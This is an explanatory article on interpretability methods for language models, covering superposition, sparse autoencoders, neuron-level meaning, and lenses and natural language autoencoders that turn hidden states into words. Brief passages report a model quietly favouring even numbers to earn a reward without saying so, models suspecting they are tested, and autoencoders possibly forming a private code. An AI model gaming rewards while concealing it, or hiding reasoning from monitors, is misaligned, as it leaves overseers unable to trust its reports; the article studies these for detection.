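Every matrix that writes to the residual stream must also be rotated, so that its output is in the new coordinates. The attention weights, MLP activations and final probabilities then stay exactly the same. So even if there is a model in which each coordinate has a clear meaning, infinitely many others mix those meanings across coordinates, yet behave identically and have the same training loss.

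Normalization complicates this slightly. Most recent models divide the hidden state by the square root of the average of its squared numbers before each attention or MLP layer. For "cats" that divisor is 1 both before and after the rotation. But older models first subtract the average of the numbers, which turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (0, 1.41) into (−0.71, 0.71), so the rotation changes the result. Both kinds of model also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. These steps are mostly easy to work around, because a programmer can move the subtraction and the multiplication into the neighbouring matrices and rotate afterwards.

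In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should stand out, but in practice some do. A March 2023 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* provisionally attributed this to Adam, the method most developers use to turn gradients into updates during training. Adam divides each coordinate's update by an estimate of how large that coordinate's recent gradients were. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each number. A gradient of (1, 0) then gives a step one unit long, but the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of (1, 1), which is 1.41 units long. Ordinary gradient descent would take equally long steps in both cases. Adam therefore treats the coordinate axes as special, but this is a side effect of its arithmetic, and a coordinate with unusual values needn't have a meaning that anyone could name.

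### More features than dimensions

Researchers call a property that a model represents, such as "this text is in French", a *feature*. If a model represents more features than its vectors have numbers, no choice of coordinates can give each feature its own number. *Superposition* is the idea that a model fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

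A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden state is the sum of the active features. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the state with the feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Active features | State | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 (from −0.5) | 0 (from −0.5) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (from −1) |
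| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, which is the *interference* between them. When one feature is active, the zeroing step removes the interference. When two are active, both come out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel completely. In any of these cases, a reader can learn little from the separate numbers. For example, if only one feature is active and the first number is −0.5, that feature could be B or C.

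The arrangement works well when features are rarely active. If each of the three is active at 1% of positions, independently of the others, two or more are active together at only about one position in 3,400. If each is active at 50% of positions, this rises to one position in two.

Crowding more features into the plane makes the errors worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts sharing two neurons, so that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This happens with five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Activating two that have one other between them gives a reading of 0.62 for the inactive one in the middle and only 0.19 for each active one.

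Large models have room for many more features. In 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.011. The interference from 100 other active features partly cancels and adds up to roughly √100 × 0.011 = 0.11, which is small compared with a reading of 1. A model could therefore hold far more than 8,192 features, as long as only a few are active at any one position.

Superposition is different from *polysemanticity*, which means that one unit responds to several unrelated things, though people often confuse the two. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study from Anthropic, used small networks to show how superposition produces polysemanticity. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition.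 After the 45-degree rotation, for example, both numbers respond to animals and to plurals, although there are only two features for two dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023, the best-known examples of polysemanticity were single neurons. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its proposed remedy was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's vectors as longer lists in which most entries are zero. In the simplest version, an encoder turns a vector x into a list of feature strengths f:

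f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

A decoder gives each entry of f a direction, multiplies the direction by the entry's strength and adds everything up to get a reconstruction x̂. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE eight times as wide as the hidden state has 32,768 entries. A researcher then collects the texts that activate each entry most strongly and tries to name what those texts have in common.

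The penalty can also favor an incorrect description. In the three-feature example, the correct description of the state (0.5, 0.87) is that A and B both have strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. But if the SAE has a spare entry, it can point that entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and reconstruct the state with a single strength of 1. This reduces the penalty to λ, so training favors learning a feature for "A and B" that the model never had.

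Two known faults of SAEs are related to this. In *splitting*, a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the list gets longer. In *absorption*, a general feature doesn't activate where a specific one already covers the case, so an "animal" entry might not activate for "cat". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both, along with the reconstruction error x − x̂, the part of the vector that no entry explains but that the model may still use. The usual summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has found something the model learned or something a network with random weights would also contain.

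Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm for SAEs faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted much of its effort from decomposing whole models to more immediate safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

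### Neurons are in a different place

The rotation argument applies to the residual stream but not to a transformer's *neurons*, the units in the middle of each MLP layer. The toy model's only neuron has an activation of 1.40 at " drink", so it adds 1.40 times its fixed vector to the hidden state there. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a real neuron's output the same way, as its activation times one fixed vector. A single neuron can therefore change every number in the hidden state, and each number includes contributions from thousands of neurons.

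Neurons are special because the MLP applies a function such as ReLU to each of them separately. If two neurons compute (1, −1), ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If you rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, you get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a meaning.

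| | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per layer at each position in Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Can they be rotated without changing the model's output? | Yes, if the weights rotate too | No |
| What one number is | One coordinate of a running total | The strength of one fixed vector |

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they used the output of the MLP layer. That output is the sum of all the fixed vectors, so it is already in residual-stream coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead.

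They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits and kept only the neurons with the largest contributions. They replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average over the dataset. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (score with the chosen neurons − score with none) / (score with all − score with none)

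If the logits differ by 4 in the intact model, by 0 when every neuron is set to its average, and by 3.8 when all but the chosen neurons are set to their averages, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect results, and so were a similar number of SAE features. The same kind of search had needed about 100 times as many units when it used the MLP's output instead of the activations.

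Another test used questions in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. This is good evidence that a few neurons can carry out a computation. The agreement test is narrow, though, because it covers only four sentence templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each. And even when a small group of neurons carries out a computation, a person may not be able to say what each neuron represents.

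### Whether single neurons have one meaning

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit behind these estimates as preliminary.

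Cammarata thinks earlier researchers, himself included, mistook ordinary generalization for superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think these inputs were unrelated. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

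The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After some improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger model has several for different kinds of car. If lack of room forced unrelated features together, the small versions should have had the most mixed neurons, but they did not. This tests the superposition explanation in only one family of image models, and language models may differ.

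The headline figure of 90% is harder to judge. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. A somewhat fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new result for the same model. According to Hindustan Times, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference isn't due to chance, though a good deal of it might come from the choice of what counts as one meaning.

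Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this complaint. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he says that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Whether the cat-and-car neuron has a single meaning depends on the definition. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Both descriptions are true. The V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but a person still can't tell from that neuron alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

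Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), improves on the question of meaning by testing prediction instead. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be a rise of 0.058, which makes the right token about 6% less likely on average. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from their strongest activations.

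AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Using only this description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the test could restore. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

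Weak activations can also have their own meanings. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and colleagues, 2026) links different ranges of a neuron's activation to different concepts, and reports that changing only the relevant range disrupts other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron. A neuron's label is therefore incomplete unless it includes the range it applies to.

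Anthropic instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, conclude that seemingly unrelated inputs can lead to the same output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

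That figure is low, but it answers a narrower question than Cammarata's. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative, so its contribution can't vary much from text to text. It is still unclear whether the vector itself mixes concepts. Shone and Dunlap name the vectors with a lens method, so their result depends on how accurate those labels are. They also confirm part of the older view, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact.

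Other researchers still assume that many neurons mix several meanings. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) score a neuron's weights against every vocabulary entry and measure the *kurtosis* of the scores, which is high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close together. With a vocabulary of six, a neuron that scores 1 on one token and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 4.2, while one that scores 1 on three tokens and 0 on the other three has a kurtosis of 1. Neurons with a single coherent meaning tend to have high kurtosis, so the method, which needs no text, searches for rotations of the weights that raise it and uses them to split a mixed neuron into readable parts.

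The evidence that individual neurons can be interpreted is now fairly strong for large activations on ordinary text in open models, but much weaker for unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggests trying gibberish, glitch tokens, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons, according to Hindustan Times. Even if one neuron clearly means "pointed object" and another clearly means "socks", the two together could contribute to something that neither label suggests. These results suggest that neurons are a better place to look for meaning than the numbers of the hidden state, but they don't make those numbers readable, because neurons and residual-stream coordinates are different things.

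### A position soon stops standing for its own token

The hidden state at a position may not describe the token there, which is easy to miss when looking at a printed token list. In the toy model, the state at " drink" is already closest to " milk" after one layer. The early layers of real models are more systematic and join the pieces of a word.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means a compass direction. Attention gives each piece access only to itself and earlier text, so the whole word is first available at the last piece.

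Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the model assembles a split word at its last piece. They split words artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", ran the model and took the hidden state at the last piece. They then fed that state back into the model as the embedding of a single token. The model could often treat it as the complete word, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. The method also worked for misspelled words and for words that have no token of their own. The model joined the pieces mainly in its early and middle layers.

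The experiment is more convincing than a probe because the model itself has to use the vector. Kaplan and colleagues also used the result to add new whole-word entries to a model's vocabulary without retraining the model, which shortened the input with little or no loss of accuracy.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at each position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a long word or a name such as "Neil Young", the probes' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers. For example, "astern" is the last token of "northeastern", and after a few layers the probes can no longer readily recover "astern" or the pieces before it from the hidden state at that position.

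"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name for this, since SipIt can still recover the exact tokens from the states of any layer. The information remains, but not in the simple format that a probe can read. Feucht and colleagues used the effect to look for words and phrases that the model treats as single units. Where probes quickly lose the ability to read the tokens, the model has probably joined them, so a program can search a text for such stretches and list them. The list is an estimate, because the method infers each unit from what the probes can no longer read.

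This account fits two results from 2026. Jain and colleagues saw growing similarity between different splits in OLMo 2, and Wang, Luo and colleagues saw word-like groups in their byte model. It also means that when a tool for highlighting important positions marks "astern", the model may be using the whole of "northeastern". The earlier pieces may look unimportant only because their content has moved to that later position.

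### Quantities that lie on a curve

Superposition and SAEs both assume that a feature is a straight direction, with more of the feature meaning a larger step along it. Some quantities don't work that way. Imagine that a model has to store one of 12 places, numbered from 0 to 11. It could put them on a straight line, where one number would show the place directly. It could also put them on a circle, with place n at

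(cos 30n°, sin 30n°)

Place 0 is then (1, 0), place 3 is (0, 1), place 6 is (−1, 0) and place 9 is (0, −1). The first number is 0 for both place 3 and place 9, so you need both numbers to tell which place the vector stands for. The advantage of the circle is that neighbouring places are 0.52 apart, compared with 0.18 on an equally wide line from −1 to 1.

A curve also causes problems for the usual way of editing a vector, which is to move it in a straight line. The point halfway between place 0 and place 6 is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any place. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* shows this problem in a model that had learned the position of a car in a simple simulation. When researchers moved the model's internal state in a straight line from one position to another, the output turned into garbage along the way. Sometimes the line crossed the curve at another point,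 and the car jumped to the position for that point.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed example in a language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, as in old plain-text documents. The model must insert a line break when the next word won't fit. For example, if lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 44, a word that takes 7 with its space would bring the total to 51, so the line must end. But the model receives only token IDs, so it has to learn how many characters each token contains.

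The researchers traced the calculation through several stages:

1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of the earlier lines. They do so by twisting one curve relative to the other, so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remains.
3. The model combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. It stores these two quantities in directions at right angles to each other, which lets a simple straight boundary separate "break" from "don't break".

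The character count lies on a curve in about six dimensions of the hidden state. Those six dimensions held 95% of the variation in the average states for counts up to 150. They don't correspond to six individual numbers in the hidden state, so the count is spread over a large share of its thousands of numbers and mixed with everything else the state holds. Reading any one of those numbers would therefore reveal little about the count, and changing it would have little effect on the count.

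An SAE represents the curve with about ten features, each active over a range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. The study compares them to place cells, which are neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. A person who found just one of these features might label it "near the end of a line" and miss that it belongs to a scale. They would have to compare the strengths of neighbouring features to get the count.

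To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the hidden state with a different one, and the model's predictions about line breaks changed accordingly. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting certain character pairs, such as "@@", which disrupted the attention heads that do the counting and caused errors in the model's estimate of the line's length. Programmers use "@@" as a marker in lists of changes to code, which probably explains why those heads respond to it.

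## Translating internal vectors into words and sentences

Every language model has an unembedding matrix, which translates the last hidden state into words by giving each vocabulary entry a score. The methods below try to do the same for earlier hidden states, whose individual numbers nobody can read. They differ mainly in how much processing they add between the vector and the words.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it typically fails |
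|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's weights | A ranked list of tokens | Gives noise in early layers |
| Tuned lens | A trained correction for each layer | A ranked list of tokens | Skips to the model's final answer |
| Jacobian lens | The weights and some sample texts | A ranked list of tokens | Misses ideas that have no one-token name |
| Activation oracle | A second model, trained to answer questions about vectors | An answer | Guesses from the question |
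| Natural language autoencoder | Two more models, trained together | A few short paragraphs | Invents details |

All of these methods return words for any vector, so a plausible readout proves little by itself. The most convincing tests change the vector and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens* multiplies a hidden state h from any layer by the unembedding matrix W:

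logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its final prediction. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

In the toy model, which has no rescaling, the vector at " drink" in "cats drink" goes through these stages:

| Stage | Vector at " drink" | Top of the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 0) | Five tokens tie at 19.5% |
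| After attention | (2.47, 1.40, 0) | "cat" and "dog", 38.4% each |
| After the MLP | (−0.34, 1.40, 1.40) | " milk", 87.9% |

In the last row, the lens output is the model's own prediction. In the middle row, the lens gives " milk" only 4.6%, although the vector already contains the number that will produce " milk", which is its second entry, 1.40. The MLP multiplies this number by (−2, 0, 1), which lowers "cat" and raises " milk", but the unembedding matrix does not include this step.

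Early layers of real models have the same problem, since many more steps follow them. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The lens takes almost no compute and works well in late layers, but we can infer very little about a vector from a word's absence in an early readout.

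The *tuned lens* is meant to correct for the missing steps. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a bias (a constant vector) that convert the layer's hidden states so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It does this well, but matching the final prediction is the wrong goal for someone who wants to know what a vector holds at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares lenses on a question about a planet, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onward and never ranked "Mars" first.

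In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned matrix hardly changed anything, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same for every input. The bias can improve predictions, for example by favouring common tokens, but it contains no information about what is in a particular vector.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and their colleagues at Anthropic published their own correction, the *Jacobian lens*, in July 2026. It measures how a small change to an earlier hidden state affects the final ones. A *Jacobian* is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a later number. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

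J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over many texts, over every position t, and over that position and all later ones (t′ ≥ t). The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

In the toy model, only the MLP comes after attention. Raising the second number slightly lowers the first by twice as much and raises the third by as much as the second, but only where the MLP's unit is active. Suppose the unit is active at half of the positions in the sample texts, so that the average effects are −1 on the first number and 0.5 on the third. The vector after attention then becomes about (1.06, 1.40, 0.70), and the readout is " milk" 44.5%, "cat" 22.5% and " drink" 15.7%.

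So the Jacobian lens gets " milk" right one step before the logit lens does. It gives " milk" a lower probability than the model does because the average includes only half of the MLP's effect. If the unit were active at one position in three, the lens would still rank "cat" first. The lens describes typical effects, so it can be wrong about a particular text.

The method averages the derivative over many texts because, on a single text, the derivative mixes a vector's general tendency to make the model produce a word with the vector's effect in that particular text. But averaging can also hide effects. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the method favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions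 along which small changes grow in a consistent way.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens to build their lens, though ten were enough to beat the other lenses. Most of the computation goes into backward passes (the calculations that produce gradients), because each text needs one for every number in the hidden state. Once the lens is built, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication.

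Because the average includes later positions, the lens can list words that the model isn't about to write. On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" leads the list at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens shows anything useful. In another test, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" led the list in the middle of the word "crookedly". For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 led the list at successively later layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

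### Swaps that change the answer

A word can appear in a readout and still play no part in the answer, so the researchers swapped words inside the model. The lens gives every token a direction in the hidden state. The program writes the hidden state as a certain amount of one direction, a certain amount of another, and a remainder:

h = a v₁ + b v₂ + rest

It then swaps a and b. In an invented example, "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the hidden state is (2.3, 0.4, 7). The hidden state is therefore 2 times "spider" plus 0.5 times "ant" plus a remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the swap, it is 0.5 times "spider" plus 2 times "ant" plus the same remainder, or (1.7, 1.6, 7).

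| Task | Swap | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "the coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name an author who wrote in a passage's language | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the same Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |
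| Give the line length of a text | numbers in the 40s → 60s | 46 | 65 |
| Continue the text with the same line length | numbers in the 40s → 60s | Breaks in about the right place | No change |

Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and then its number of legs. If the swap instead changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

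Swaps also failed often in a broader test, where a single swap, such as France for China, had to produce the right capital, language or continent depending on the question. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

The failures in the lower half of the table show two limits of the lens. First, a word in the readout doesn't have to matter for what the model is doing. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts in both language tasks, but changing it affected only the question about authors. Second, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. In the line-length task, no numbers appeared in the readout when the model only had to continue the text, although it must have kept track of the length to break lines in the right place. Earlier Anthropic work found this kind of character count on a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

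The lens leaves out most of what a hidden state holds. At any position, about 25 of the lens's directions are active to a meaningful degree, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. But that small part has a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the researchers used a separate method to find the vector for that step, then split it in two. Swapping the part that the lens can express changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

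The lens can also show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude, so it appears as "black", and a person has to guess the rest. The researchers' experimental extension to longer words shows "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

### What happened on Qwen and GPT-2

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 sample texts. (The "global workspace" is a theory from neuroscience about how the brain shares selected information among many processes. The lens works the same way whether or not the comparison holds.) The review accepts the main claims, but its results were mixed:

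| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Steps in a different language from the answer | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognizing a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Questions with a hidden factual step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The third row matters most because it covers cases like the spider example. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France" at every depth, the "France" swap may work only because the two directions overlap. The review attributes this result to overly easy questions that Qwen could answer without a real intermediate step. It attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to either experimenter error or a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but until someone tests them, the evidence that hidden steps can be swapped comes mainly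 from Anthropic's own models.

The Qwen work also shows how much the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These tokens appeared in readouts of ambiguous text, such as puns and crossword clues. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognized fewer puns. The result is preliminary, but a model without such tokens might do the same thing, and the lens would have no token to show for it.

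The Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the token that the model considered most likely to come next. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium one (355 million), with a near tie at the remaining layer. Using 150 sample texts instead of 30 didn't help. Leaving out the first tokens of each text, whose hidden states are unusually large, improved the ranks up to twentyfold in the small model, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer.

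Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure, since the GPT-2 test measured only prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was the best at showing known intermediate steps on all six kinds of prompt they tried. A lens that lists "spider" just before the model writes "8" scores badly on prediction but well on revealing the intermediate step.

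That doesn't explain everything, because the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions further ahead, where averaging over later positions should have given it an advantage. Model size may be the reason. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may rarely work out an unspoken step, which would leave the Jacobian lens little to find. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. A fairer test would use questions that GPT-2 answers correctly and that require a known hidden step. For now, the logit lens is the better choice for predicting a small model's next token, and whether the Jacobian lens reveals anything else in such a model is an open question.

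### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of tokens can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. A *natural language autoencoder* returns sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle step is ordinary text.

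It uses two extra models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one hidden state, which takes the place of a token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the first layers of its copy, reads the description and produces a vector. It never sees the original vector or the original text.
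3. The training program compares the two vectors. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small difference.

If z is the description of h and R(z) is the rebuilt vector, the loss is

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

and the share of variance explained is

1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A share of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. For example, take just two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the rebuilt vectors are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the squared error is 0.125 each time, so the share is 1 − 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.75.

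This loss doesn't reward readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the share of variance explained kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, and they penalize the verbalizer for moving far from its starting style. The share of variance explained is 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

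The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Because each hidden state needs its own description, reading every position becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

The method's best-documented success was helping researchers find a mistake in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and much more often than they mentioned other foreign languages, as if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Anthropic also uses the method to look for suspicion of being tested that doesn't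 appear in a model's output.

### Editing a description

Since the reconstructor turns text into a vector, a person can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of that line.

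They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ to the hidden state at the line break:

h → h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time, giving lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright with the rebuilt vector had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

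A second test avoids an obvious objection to the first, which is that adding a vector made from a text full of mice would make any model more likely to say "mouse", even if the original description was wrong. In the second test, the model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit named no number. A random vector had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

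They also tested for private codes by rewriting the descriptions without changing their meaning. If the wording or order carried a hidden message, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French should make the reconstruction much worse. Each change caused only a small drop in reconstruction quality, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions caused a larger drop, but both changes also remove real information.

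### Why themes are safer than details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. At the carrot couplet, one description referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that didn't exist. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which isn't in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

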